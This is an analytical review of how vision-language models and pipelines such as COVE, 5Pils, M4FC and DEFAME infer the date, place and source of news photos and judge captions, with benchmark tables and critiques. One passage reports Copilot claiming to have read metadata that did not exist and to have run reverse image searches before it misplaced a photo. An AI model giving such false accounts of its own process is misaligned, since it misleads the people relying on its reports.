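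The two tests also differ in their pictures and prompts. LLaVA always guessed a date in 2024, and guesses earn a good Δ, so the missing fields can't explain the whole drop. But the low date scores on 5Pils-OOC should not count as a measure of what these systems can do with complete pages. Running COVE again with the publication dates included would be an easy way to test this.

Ullrich and Drchal pass on each page's text with a note that it appeared next to an image similar to the one in the claim. They leave out the matching image because several similar pictures might confuse the model. The note is a good idea, since the text alone may not show why the page was included. Marking where the picture appears on the page would be better still, because the sentences around it are the most likely to describe it.

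## Prompting with text, with the image, or with both

In its last step, the 5Pils baseline builds a prompt from an image, up to three web pages and four questions. To find out which inputs a model needs, Tonglet and colleagues asked the questions with the image alone, with the text of the pages alone, and with both.

The experiment is from 2024, and its models are long out of date. Meta's Llama 2 reads only text, while LLaVA 1.5, an open research model, and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 also read images. The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and LLaVA, which fit on a single graphics card. The scores are out of date too, but later papers have built on the design, and its problems are still instructive.

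The team tested only GPT-4 in all three settings, because Llama 2 can't process images and they did not run LLaVA on text alone. They ran each combination three times, with the randomness set low, and averaged the scores.

### The prompt

When the model gets both inputs, the prompt begins by telling it to answer a question using an image and online articles that used the image. The articles follow as numbered pieces of evidence, and then the question. When the model gets only the image or only the text, the opening mentions only that input. Each question has its own prompt, so one image takes four calls, and the model can't use its answer about the date when answering the question about the place.

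| Context question | Wording | Kind of answer requested |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Who is the source/author of the image?" | One or more people or entities |
| Date | "When was the image taken?" | One or more dates |
| Location | "Where was the image taken?" | One or more locations |
| Motivation | "Why was the image taken?" | Not specified |

All four prompts ask for an answer "in a few words". This is poorly suited to how answers about motivation are scored, because METEOR gives little credit to a short answer when the reference is long.

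The prompt also doesn't specify how detailed the answer should be. A model that answers "2013" or "Philippines" has followed it, even if the reference gives a day and a town. LLaVA often answered with only a year or a country.

The prompt leaves out the date of the claim, which every fact-checker has. A picture can't be newer than the claim that uses it, so this date limits when the picture could have been taken. When Tonglet and colleagues later tested vision-language models for NewsRECON, they gave a range of valid dates in the prompt, ending on 31 December 2021 for TARA and 31 December 2023 for 5Pils-OOC. A newsroom could easily end the range on the date of each claim. The paper has no test without the range, so it isn't clear how much it helps.

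### Results without demonstrations

These are the scores from the 2024 experiment when the prompt contained no solved examples:

| Input | Model | Source (ROUGE-L) | Date (exact match) | Date (Δ) | Location (ROUGE-L) | Location (COΔ) | Motivation (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | LLaVA | 1.2 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 17.0 | 3.3 |
| Picture | GPT-4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 15.7 | 27.3 | 11.1 |
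| Text | Llama 2 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 44.8 | 15.7 |
| Text | GPT-4 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Both | LLaVA | 6.7 | 5.1 | 39.4 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 4.2 |
| Both | GPT-4 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 19.9 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 15.5 |

The page text made the biggest difference. Adding it to the picture nearly tripled LLaVA's Δ for dates and more than doubled its COΔ for places. The models could hardly date anything from the picture alone. LLaVA got no date exactly right, and GPT-4 got about two right in three runs through the whole test set.

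Even with the pages, the models got only 5% to 8% of the dates exactly right, so much of the rise in Δ must come from dates that were close but not exact.

For places, however, GPT-4 scored 27.3% on COΔ from the picture alone, only four points less than from the text alone. A picture can show a landmark or a road sign in a particular language, but it seldom shows a date.

### What the picture adds to the text

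Tonglet and colleagues conclude that combining the image and text works best for source and motivation. For date and location, they find that the combination does as well as the text alone or worse. They infer that the models are poor at working out a picture's date and location, and that a model's interpretation of the picture can override correct information in the text.

The conclusion about location seems to rest largely on Llama 2, which did better with the text alone than either vision-language model did with both inputs. That comparison changes both the model and the input. But GPT-4's location scores rose on all four measures when it received the image as well as the text, with COΔ going from 31.4% to 36.8%. Its location scores from text alone varied by about three points between runs, much more than in the other settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though nothing suggests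 that adding the image lowered them.

GPT-4's date scores fell when the prompt included the image as well as the text, from 23.7% to 19.9% on Δ and from 7.6% to 6.3% on exact matches. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 396 dated images, which would mean GPT-4 got 30 dates exactly right from the text alone and 25 from both inputs.

The override explanation doesn't fit the lower date scores very well. The team sorted the errors in GPT-4's answers for 100 pictures by cause, and the errors from misreading a picture were all on questions about location or motivation. Missing answers are a likelier cause, because GPT-4 often declined to give a date and its content filter blocked some requests with violent pictures.

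The model affected the scores more than the input did. With the same text and no picture, Llama 2 scored about 14 points higher than GPT-4 on Δ and 13 points higher on COΔ, while adding the picture changed GPT-4's scores by four or five points. Llama 2 scored higher mostly because it always gave an estimate. GPT-4 got more of the dates exactly right.

LLaVA could have provided a second test of the image's effect, because its language part descends from Llama 2. With both inputs, it did slightly better than Llama 2 on Δ and somewhat worse on COΔ. But LLaVA also went through extra training, so the effect of the image can't be separated from the effect of that training. Running LLaVA on the text alone would have settled the question with little extra work.

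The authors' conclusion holds up better for source. GPT-4's ROUGE-L rose from 4.2% to 6.5% with the picture, perhaps because some pictures carry a watermark or an agency's logo. For motivation, GPT-4's METEOR score rose from 12.6% to 15.5% with the picture, but Llama 2 scored 15.7% without it. GPT-4 was ahead of Llama 2 on ROUGE-L, so which model did better on motivation depends on the metric.

The paper also doesn't report separate scores for images with and without retrieved web pages. The search probably found nothing for about a third of the images, and for those a text-only prompt contains no evidence. Including the image must help most in these cases. The averages don't show whether it also helps when a page already gives the date and place.

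### Turning the picture into words

COVE handles the picture differently. A text model, Llama 3, answers the questions, and it never receives the picture itself. It gets a description, which Tonglet and colleagues produce as follows:

1. LLaVA-NeXT, a newer version of LLaVA, writes one caption for the whole picture and one for the people in it.
2. A Google tool finds the objects in the picture. The system crops the picture to each object, and LLaVA-NeXT describes the crop by answering a question written for that kind of object.
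3. CLIP compares the picture with the names and pictures of Wikipedia entries, such as politicians and landmarks, and the system keeps the close matches.

The team then kept the model the same and removed parts of the evidence to see what each contributed. They used a sample of 1,500 picture-caption pairs from NewsCLIPpings, a collection of news photographs with true and mismatched captions.

| Evidence for Llama 3 | Source (METEOR) | Date (Δ) | Location (COΔ) | Motivation (METEOR) | People (F1) | Event (METEOR) |
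|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web results | 11.2 | 43.7 | 49.6 | 10.8 | 45.1 | 17.7 |
| Description of the picture | 1.5 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Web captions and description | 14.1 | 48.2 | 54.5 | 10.7 | 53.6 | 21.0 |

The web results in the first row include labels that Google attaches to a picture, which the third row leaves out. The only other change is the description, which raised the scores for date and location by almost five points each and the score for people by more than eight. This counts against the 2024 conclusion that the picture doesn't help with date and location. News photographs often show politicians and other public figures, and knowing who is in a picture narrows down when it was taken.

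Some of the gain could come from the caption being checked, because the system takes some of its Wikipedia candidates from that caption and half of the captions in NewsCLIPpings are true. The candidates also have to resemble the picture, however. The gain may also not carry over to the pictures fact-checkers work on. When the team examined a sample of COVE's wrong verdicts on 5Pils-OOC, a third came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries, compared with none of the errors they examined on the news photographs. CLIP apparently matches people and places in Africa and South Asia less well.

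The description alone was a poor substitute for the web results (second row of the table), though abstentions account for part of the gap.

### When the picture and the text disagree

The worry in the 2024 study was that a model might trust the picture over a correct page, but the opposite also happens. Tonglet and colleagues looked at 50 TARA pictures that Qwen2.5-VL had answered questions about twice, once from the picture alone and once with three related news articles.

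- In five cases, the articles led the model from a wrong location to the right one.
- In six cases, they led it from the right location to a wrong one.
- In three cases, the model kept its correct answer although the articles were irrelevant.

The articles helped on balance over the whole test set, so the text is worth including despite the six losses in this sample. Those losses are a reason not to treat the text as conclusive. The team suggests resolving conflicts between the articles, or between the articles and the image, before the model answers.

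*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) tests more directly whether a model follows the text or the image, by pairing ordinary photographs with text that contradicts them. It covers 20 open models and GPT-4o mini. A similar test with news pictures would be useful, because pages that repeat a false claim are common in reverse image search results, and a model that always follows the text would repeat the claim too.

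### What demonstrations changed

In the 2024 experiment, the team also tried adding one or two demonstrations to the prompt, but only for the models that received both picture and text. For each test picture, they used CLIP to find the most similar pictures in the training set and added the solved questions for those pictures as demonstrations.

In the printed template, a demonstration contains web pages, a question and the correct answer, but no picture. It can therefore show a model what a good answer looks like and how to take one from a page, but not how to use a picture.

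| Model | Demonstrations | Source (ROUGE-L) | Date (exact match) | Date (Δ) | Location (ROUGE-L) | Location (COΔ) | Motivation (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 39.4 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA | 1 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.6 | 44.9 | 14.1 |
| LLaVA | 2 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 37.7 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 19.9 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 36.2 | 16.6 |
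| GPT-4 | 2 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 34.8 | 17.0 |

The largest change is in LLaVA's answers about motivation. One demonstration more than tripled the METEOR score, and a second did not raise it further. An example from another case can't teach a model why a photographer took this picture, so LLaVA probably learned to phrase its answers like the references. Tonglet and colleagues also think the examples helped by showing the type of answer expected.

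COVE scored about ten points higher than the rebuilt 5Pils baseline on the motivation question, both on news photographs (11.6% against 1.5%) and on 5Pils-OOC. COVE's prompts contain four to eight examples, while the baseline's seem to have had none. Much of COVE's advantage on this question could therefore come from the examples rather than from its richer evidence.

LLaVA's location answers are harder to explain. COΔ rose by nine points with two demonstrations, but ROUGE-L hardly moved, so the answers got closer on the map without sharing many more words with the references. The team says the demonstrations taught LLaVA to give a town where it had given only a country. But similar pictures may tend to come from the same part of the world, in which case LLaVA could score better just by copying a place from a demonstration. A baseline that answers with the location of the most similar training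 picture would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

GPT-4 gained less, probably because it already followed the instructions well. Its source answers improved steadily from 6.5% to 8.1%, a gain much larger than the differences between runs. Its motivation answers also improved a little, but its location answers did not. LLaVA's source answers got slightly worse with two demonstrations.

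The demonstrations made answers about dates worse. The team read the answers and found that the models had replaced some correct dates with a date from a demonstration. The effect is clearest for LLaVA, whose Δ dropped by more than four points with one demonstration. The evidence for GPT-4 is weak, because its Δ rose with one demonstration and fell with two, and the drop in exact matches from 6.3% to 5.6% amounts to about three pictures.

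Choosing examples by similarity may encourage this copying, since the pages for two similar pictures often describe the same kind of event. A prompt about a military convoy might include a solved example about another convoy, whose date is plausible but wrong for the new picture. COVE avoids this by using the same demonstrations for every picture. Tonglet and colleagues picked and labelled them by hand from a sample of 100 news photographs. They did not compare these fixed examples with a prompt that had none, so their benefit is unmeasured.

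Since each question already has its own prompt, a system could use demonstrations for motivation and leave them out for the date, which would be a sensible default for small models. Newer models may not need demonstrations even for motivation, judging by the scores on M4FC.

### One prompt for seven questions

For M4FC, Geng and colleagues use a single prompt without demonstrations. The model receives the picture and up to 20 web pages, and it has to identify the people, things, event, date, location, motivation and source, in that order. It must reply in an exact format and leave an item blank if there is no answer. The paper lists the claim among the inputs for this task, but the printed prompt has no place for it.

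A single prompt takes less compute than seven. It also lets a model use its earlier answers, because it has already named the people and the event by the time it gets to the date. But a wrong event could then lead to a wrong date and place. Neither this paper nor the 2024 study compares the two designs on the same pictures.

The team tested three open vision-language models and two inexpensive closed ones, GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. They also tested COVE without its search for images that match the caption. They ran each system once on the 1,353 test images for this task.

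| Item | InternVL2.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Llama 3.2 11B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | COVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (F1) | 24.4 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 34.5 |
| Things (METEOR) | 13.4 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 22.7 | 12.1 |
| Event (METEOR) | 8.0 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 15.8 | 14.4 |
| Date (Δ) | 21.6 | 30.3 | 29.1 | 20.4 | 23.9 | 17.3 |
| Location (COΔ) | 26.5 | 45.0 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
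| Motivation (METEOR) | 9.5 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 16.6 | 16.2 |
| Source (METEOR) | 4.8 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 1.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL has the best scores for date, location, motivation and event, Gemini for people and things, and Llama 3.2 for source. Qwen2.5-VL's lead for motivation is tiny, and a second run could easily reverse it. Gemini's lead for things is large, and it does seem better at naming what is in a picture.

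Surprisingly, a small open model beat GPT-4o mini on six of the seven items. Blank answers may be part of the reason, because the prompt allows them and they score zero, but the paper doesn't report what share of items each model left blank. GPT-4o mini did often refuse a different task in the same paper, predicting why someone had made a claim. Geng and colleagues told the models not to reply that they lacked information when giving verdicts, but gave no such instruction for the context questions, so the scores again favour models that guess.

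COVE came last for source, date and things, although it works in several steps and the others answer in one. It uses older and smaller models than some of the other systems, so the table is not a fair test of whether answering in steps helps. COVE compares best on motivation and event. It is the only system given demonstrations, but Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini did equally well on motivation without any, so newer models may be able to phrase a suitable answer on their own.

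The table is hard to interpret mainly because the models often had no text. After filtering, the search found pages for only 48.6% of the pictures in M4FC, an average of four pages each. For the rest, the model had only the picture. The scores therefore combine two settings from the 2024 experiment, picture alone and picture with text, and the paper does not report them separately. A model that reads pages well could get the same average as one that recognizes places well.

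The mixture also rules out a simple comparison with 2024. The best Δ on M4FC is 30.3%, lower than LLaVA's 39.4% on 5Pils, but this doesn't show that the newer models are worse at dating pictures. The M4FC pictures come from many more countries, fewer of them have pages, and LLaVA always gave a date.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned the answers in training. All five models have knowledge cutoffs in 2023, so the researchers compared scores on claims from 2023 and 2024 and found no drop. The comparison covers extracting claims, predicting intent and giving verdicts, but not the context questions. Memory might matter more for those, since a model could have memorized a famous photograph even if the fact-check wasn't in its training data.

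### Newer models

Small open models have not clearly improved at recognizing news pictures since 2024, although models have improved greatly on most benchmarks. In the NewsRECON tests on TARA, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 got fewer places and fewer dates exactly right from the picture alone than their predecessors did.

Tonglet and colleagues still expect these test sets to become too easy as new models learn more about past events, and they call for quarterly or annual updates. That seems right for large models, which can store far more about old news than small ones. Among small models, however, newer ones did not always do better on this task.

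CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the largest models in a form closer to how the public uses them. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by agency photojournalists and asked whether each picture was real, and for its location, date and source. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They could search the web, but the researchers did not supply any pages.

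An answer counted as right only if it had the correct location, date and photographer. The chatbots met that standard on 14 of 280 queries (5%). GPT-5, then the newest version of ChatGPT, did best, getting just over a quarter right. If each chatbot answered an equal share of the queries, GPT-5 got about 11 of 40 right, and the other six together got about three of 240. The chatbots did best on location, worse on date and worst on the photographer, much the same order as in the 2024 study.

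Most of the chatbots failed because they described the picture in words and then ran text searches on the description, which would also fit many other pictures. A version of ChatGPT described a photograph of earthquake damage in Morocco as a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling and wrongly attributed the damage to the shelling of Ukraine.

The method sometimes works. Perplexity identified a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia from the licence plates, the buildings and the colour of the water, and also found the photographer. Given the same picture, Grok put too much weight on a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and answered that the floods were in Venice, Italy.

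A person could have answered all of these questions fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search. GPT-5's lead seems to come partly from finding pages that contained the same picture, since it sometimes returned their addresses. But it did so inconsistently, and it could draw the wrong conclusion when it found nothing. It labelled a Reuters photograph from Gaza as AI-generated, giving as its reason that a thorough search had not found the picture in any reputable outlet.

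Longer research modes produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones. Copilot claimed to have read a photograph's metadata, which the uploaded screenshot did not contain, and to have run three reverse image searches. It then placed the photograph, which showed an earthquake in Myanmar, at a cathedral in Moscow.

The best chatbots of 2025 did much better when asked only for a photo's location. Bellingcat, a group that investigates news events from public material, ran 500 tests in June 2025. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the clear winner was o4-mini-high, a version of ChatGPT, while Google Lens beat most of the other models. But the same version of ChatGPT did poorly in the Tow Center's test of whether chatbots could find out where a picture came from, labelling six of the ten genuine photographs as AI-generated.

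The 5% is a poor guide to what chatbots can do now, because it comes from only ten photographs and their makers have released much stronger models since August 2025. The finding about search is more likely to last, because a description will always match more pictures than the picture itself does. A fact-checker who uses a chatbot today would do well to run the reverse image search separately and paste in the pages, which is in effect what the 5Pils baseline does.

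Testing newer chatbots on 5Pils would not be fair, because with open web access they could find the fact-checks. The Tow Center avoided this by using genuine photographs, which the chatbots had to trace to news sites and agencies. A fair test on pictures that have circulated with false claims would need new cases or a search that filters out the fact-checks.

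## Answering in steps and judging a caption from the answers

The 5Pils baseline puts a picture, its web pages and one question into a single prompt and keeps whatever answer the model writes. Human fact-checkers usually gather several kinds of clues, answer what they can, and use those answers to find the rest. Tonglet and colleagues designed COVE to work in a similar way and to finish by judging the caption, which the baseline does not do.

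### COVE's six steps

1. COVE collects captions from the web. A reverse image search supplies captions from pages that carry the picture. A second search enters the caption under test into Google. If an image it returns has a CLIP similarity above 0.92 with the picture, COVE treats the two as the same and keeps that page's caption too.
2. It looks for Wikipedia entries whose names or images resemble the picture. The candidates are names from the caption and the five closest entries in an index of six million. For people, the comparison of images uses faces.
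3. LLaVA-NeXT describes the picture in words.
4. Llama 3 predicts seven items from this evidence, one at a time: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. It may also answer "unknown".
5. If the date or the location is still unknown, COVE tries to work it out with Wikipedia.
6. Llama 3 compares the caption with the seven items and gives a verdict.

COVE's fifth step, finding the date, runs only if COVE already has the location and at least one of the people, the event or the motivation. Llama 3 then writes up to three questions, a search tool finds a Wikipedia passage for each, and Llama 3 answers from the passages. A last prompt checks whether those answers are enough to determine the date.

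Suppose COVE had worked out that the Kabul photograph showed an evacuation from Tacloban after a typhoon. It could look up when the typhoon struck and answer "November 2013", even if no page with the photograph gave a date. Mistakes also carry over to later steps. If COVE had accepted Kabul as the location, the same lookup would probably have returned August 2021.

In the sixth step, the model writes out its reasoning and then chooses "accurate", "out-of-context" or a hedged version of either. A hedged answer counts as the unhedged label. The team also trained a small classifier, DeBERTa, on 5,000 NewsCLIPpings examples to do this job.

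COVE uses three rules to judge some captions before the sixth step. It accepts a caption if the reverse image search finds exactly the same words with the picture, or if a search for the caption returns the same picture. It rejects a caption if the caption search finds exactly the same words under a clearly different picture. On a collection of news photographs, the rules raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.3%. They suit this collection because each false caption in it is the true caption of another photograph.

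The rules have less evidence to use on real misinformation, and the second rule looks risky because a search for a viral claim may well return the picture that circulates with it. But none of the wrong verdicts the team examined on 5Pils-OOC came from the rules. Geng and colleagues left out the caption search when they ran COVE on M4FC because it has little effect on real misinformation.

### What the steps add

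The table compares COVE with the 5Pils baseline, rebuilt with LLaVA-NeXT.

| Item | News photographs, baseline | News photographs, COVE | 5Pils-OOC, baseline | 5Pils-OOC, COVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (METEOR) | 3.4 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Date (Δ) | 28.9 | 41.5 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Location (COΔ) | 38.7 | 51.6 | 21.8 | 28.9 |
| Motivation (METEOR) | 1.5 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| People (F1) | 39.9 | 49.0 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
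| Things (METEOR) | 9.9 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Event (METEOR) | 15.4 | 22.4 | 4.8 | 9.4 |

COVE scores higher than the baseline on every item. Its lead for the location of news photographs is about 13 points, not the 19 the paper reports. The paper's main results list the baseline's score there as 32.7%, but its appendix gives that figure for METEOR and 38.7% for COΔ.

COVE also uses a different model, more evidence and solved examples, so the ablations are a better guide than this comparison to the effect of the steps themselves. On news photographs, describing the picture improved most of the answers, but including the labels that Google attaches to a picture lowered the source score from 14.1% to 11.2%.

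Filling gaps from Wikipedia mattered most on 5Pils-OOC, where it raised the location score by 6.1 points and the date score from 3.3% to 7.0%. The date score is still low. An answer that is ten years off scores 9% on Δ, so an average of 7% almost certainly means that COVE left most dates blank. COVE got 1.1% of the dates exactly right, or about seven pictures if all 624 have a date, compared with about three for the baseline.

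The gain is still worth having, since there is little other evidence about these pictures. Tonglet and colleagues suggest dropping this step first when computing power is short, because it takes many model calls. That is sound advice for news photographs, where web captions usually give the date, but on 5Pils-OOC the step provides more than half of the date score.

### Two other ways to divide the work

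*GETReason* divides the work among several model calls and does not search the web. One call lists the people and objects in the picture and how they relate, and a second infers the overall idea of the scene. A third writes tailored prompts for three more calls, which predict the event, the time and the place. Each of these three then receives the others' answers and predicts again.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, this procedure scored 60.4% on TARA, against 53.3% for a single prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Most of the gain came from the location score, which rose from 51.1% to 69.4%, while the date score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The exchange of answers added little, raising the total on WikiTiLo, a collection of photographs labelled with time and country, from 37.7% to 38.2%.

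With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the gain was larger, from 35.9% to 51.3%, but the single prompt may have been a weak baseline. The model scored 8.2% on dates with that prompt, but 59.3% with a plain prompt in the NewsRECON tests by Tonglet and colleagues. The two tests use different TARA pictures and treat missing detail differently, but such a wide gap suggests that the model often left the date blank when given the single prompt. In the NewsRECON tests, where the plain prompt got the model to answer, GETReason's procedure did not help.

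DEFAME (Braun, Rothermel et al., 2024) works toward a verdict without a fixed list of questions. A vision-language model chooses from web search, image search, reverse image search and a program that guesses which country an image shows. The system runs the chosen tools, adds a summary of the results to a report, assesses the claim against it, and gives a verdict with a justification. If the verdict is "not enough information", the model chooses tools again, for up to three rounds.

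On VERITE, a collection of 1,001 true and false image-caption pairs, DEFAME with GPT-4o was right 83.9% of the time, and GPT-4o alone 78.7%. The gap was much wider on 300 claims from after GPT-4o's knowledge ended, 69.7% against 35.2%, which shows how much a model's memory can contribute on older test sets. Braun and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on VERITE again:

- Without reverse image search, accuracy fell to 73.7%, below GPT-4o with no tools at all.
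- Without the country guesses, it fell to 80.6%.
- With a single round, it fell to 82.8%.
- Without the written discussion, it stayed at 83.8%.

For captions of this kind, finding the picture matters far more than the number of reasoning steps. DEFAME also sometimes accepted a claim as soon as it found any image that fitted the text, even if it wasn't the image in the claim. COVE should be less likely to make that mistake, because it first establishes what the picture in the claim shows.

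Newer models need such scaffolding less. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested DEFAME on 1,000 claims from early 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. Each claim has a score from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (sound). Performance is measured by mean squared error, so lower is better, and a completely reversed verdict has a squared error of 4.

| Claims | Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | DEFAME with Claude Opus 4.6 |
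|---|---|---|
| All | 0.183 | 0.282 |
| With images | 0.134 | 0.157 |
| With videos | 0.210 | 0.411 |
| Sound claims | 0.161 | 0.440 |
| False or misleading claims | 0.202 | 0.123 |

The plain model was better overall, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 also did better without DEFAME. Three of DEFAME's four creators co-wrote the paper, so they had no motive to make it look bad. But DEFAME was designed for text and images, and on claims with images the gap is small enough that a second run might change it. The larger problem is that DEFAME with Claude rejects too many sound claims.

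An early step can also make an error that no later step corrects. The first step of *MultiReflect*, a pipeline by Kangur, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), labels a caption as out of context before any search if the model thinks it doesn't fit the picture. That check was right only 68% of the time.

### Judging the caption

Tonglet and colleagues compared COVE's verdicts with those of three earlier systems. RED-DOT and AITR are classifiers trained on vectors representing the picture, the caption and the evidence. *SNIFFER* (2024) is a vision-language model tuned to explain mismatches. It checks the caption against the picture (the internal check) and against text from the web (the external check). The last three columns refer to 5Pils-OOC, where half of the captions are accurate, so random guessing would score 50%.

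| System | Accuracy, news photographs | Accuracy, 5Pils-OOC | Accurate captions accepted | False captions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3 | 46.8 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| AITR | 93.5 | 52.6 | 81.4 | 23.9 |
| SNIFFER | 88.4 | 56.3 | 86.4 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3 with the 5Pils baseline's context | 77.2 | 55.7 | 42.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3 with COVE's context | 86.7 | 58.2 | 33.0 | 83.3 |
| DeBERTa with COVE's context | 87.9 | 56.7 | 47.6 | 65.9 |
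| Llama 3 with the reference context | 95.1 | 95.9 | 99.7 | 92.1 |
| DeBERTa with the reference context | 94.1 | 80.7 | 100.0 | 61.4 |

The older systems did well on the kind of data they had trained on, but little better than chance, or worse, on pictures from fact-checks. SNIFFER is typical. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), which builds a chatbot on SNIFFER, its underlying model scored 47.4% on news photographs before tuning and almost 90% after, but only 56.3% on real misinformation. RED-DOT and AITR had learned a crude shortcut of labelling every picture that had web captions as out of context.

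COVE has the highest accuracy on 5Pils-OOC without the reference context, but it judges only about 24 more of the 1,248 captions correctly than SNIFFER does. It reaches that accuracy by rejecting most captions, including two thirds of the accurate ones. Only 55% of the captions it rejects in this test are false, so a rejection is very weak evidence that a caption is false.

Missing items seem to be a large part of the problem. One accurate caption put the British politicians David Cameron and Nick Clegg at the London Olympic Park in 2012. COVE had identified both men but not the date or place, and Llama 3 rejected the caption because nothing in the context supported those details.

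Accuracy rises to 95.9% when the judge is given the reference context instead of the predicted one. Tonglet and colleagues take this as confirmation that a comprehensive and accurate context leads to good verdicts. The general point is surely right, but the figure is too high because GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions in 5Pils-OOC from the reference date, location and motivation, and was told to add nothing new. The judge therefore has the easy task of comparing these captions with the facts they were written from, and it accepts 99.7% of them.

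A caption from the US Air Force might also mention the type of aircraft or the number of passengers. The reference context would not support those details, so a judge as strict as Llama 3 might well reject the caption.

The 92.1% for false captions is more informative because real people wrote those captions. It is probably a little too high as well, since the reference context comes from the article that debunked the caption and is likely to cover the detail that was wrong. DeBERTa caught only 61.4% of them with the same context. It had trained on captions taken from other photographs, which tend to be wrong in several ways at once, whereas a real false caption may be wrong only about the year.

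Web captions can repeat the false story, so the team also tested COVE with evidence from only eleven established outlets, such as Reuters and the BBC. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points, and COVE caught fewer false captions. Most of the outlets are American or British, so the filter probably removed many of the pages that covered events in East Africa and South Asia.

### Predicted context or the pages themselves

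COVE gives the judge a summary of the evidence. The judge could also read the evidence directly, and the two experiments that compare these options have conflicting results.

On news photographs, Llama 3 judged captions correctly 88.3% of the time with COVE's summarized context and 78.2% of the time with the raw evidence. It caught 89.8% of false captions with the summarized context but only 60.7% with the raw evidence.

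On M4FC, the pages were better. Geng and colleagues gave two models the picture and the claim, and then added other material.

| Added to the picture and claim | GPT-4o mini, F1 | GPT-4o mini, accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, F1 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.9 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 54.8 |
| Predicted context | 73.7 | 62.6 | 68.9 | 55.0 |
| Web pages | 77.6 | 68.8 | 74.3 | 63.3 |
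| Web pages and the predictions from all other tasks | 78.3 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| Reference context | 88.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 78.2 |

For GPT-4o mini, adding the web pages raised F1 by 5.7 points, while adding the context predicted from those pages raised it by only 1.8. The answering step therefore lost about two thirds of the benefit, either by omitting information or by getting it wrong. Geng and colleagues also conclude that many errors arise while the model works out the context.

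Even with the retrieved pages, GPT-4o mini fell 11 points short of the score with the reference context. Much of that gap must come from missing evidence rather than the answering step, because the search found pages for fewer than half of the images.

The different results on the two test sets probably have two causes. First, COVE's context is much better for news photographs than for pictures from fact-checks, so its summary loses less. Second, the judges differ. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, may need the evidence sorted for it, while GPT-4o mini can find the relevant sentence on its own. If so, the summary should matter less as models improve. Giving the judge both the answers and the pages is the safest design, since it was never worse here than giving it the pages alone, though it was hardly better.

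A step before the answers can lower the score more. When the models had to extract the claim from a screenshot of the post, GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 71.9% to 61.7%, and adding all the other predictions and the pages raised it only to 62.9%.

The paper gives no baseline for these F1 scores, but one can be worked out from its other figures. With only the picture and the claim, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 72.4% and a recall of 71.4%. If those refer to false claims, then for every 100 false claims the model missed 28.6 and wrongly flagged 27.2 true ones, a total of 55.8 errors. Its accuracy was 60.9%, so those errors are 39.1% of all claims. That means there are about 143 claims for every 100 false ones, so about 70% of the test claims are false. The other rows give the same share.

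A system that called every claim false would then have an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 82.4%. That is better than any version in the table except the one with the reference context. The differences between versions still show which material helps, but without the reference context neither model gave verdicts that a fact-checker could use.

The 70% also raises a doubt about the 88.9%. The paper says this test uses the version of M4FC with its natural mix of verdicts, where only 5.9% of claims are true. A 30% share of true claims is much closer to the 26% in the balanced version, where GPT-4o wrote most of the true claims from the reference context. If the test used that version, the 88.9% is inflated in the same way as COVE's 95.9%.

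### Evidence by language

Geng and colleagues also tested verdicts on claims in ten languages. Each cell gives F1 without the web pages and then with them.

| Language | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.1 / 81.1 | 63.1 / 70.1 | 68.4 / 73.1 | 31.7 / 42.6 |
| Dutch | 72.6 / 82.4 | 65.7 / 63.0 | 73.5 / 74.7 | 40.2 / 44.5 |
| English | 76.1 / 78.1 | 68.4 / 76.3 | 71.5 / 74.6 | 60.7 / 58.3 |
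| French | 73.3 / 80.0 | 68.3 / 74.3 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 43.3 / 43.3 |
| German | 69.1 / 68.3 | 64.3 / 69.5 | 74.5 / 81.4 | 47.8 / 44.4 |
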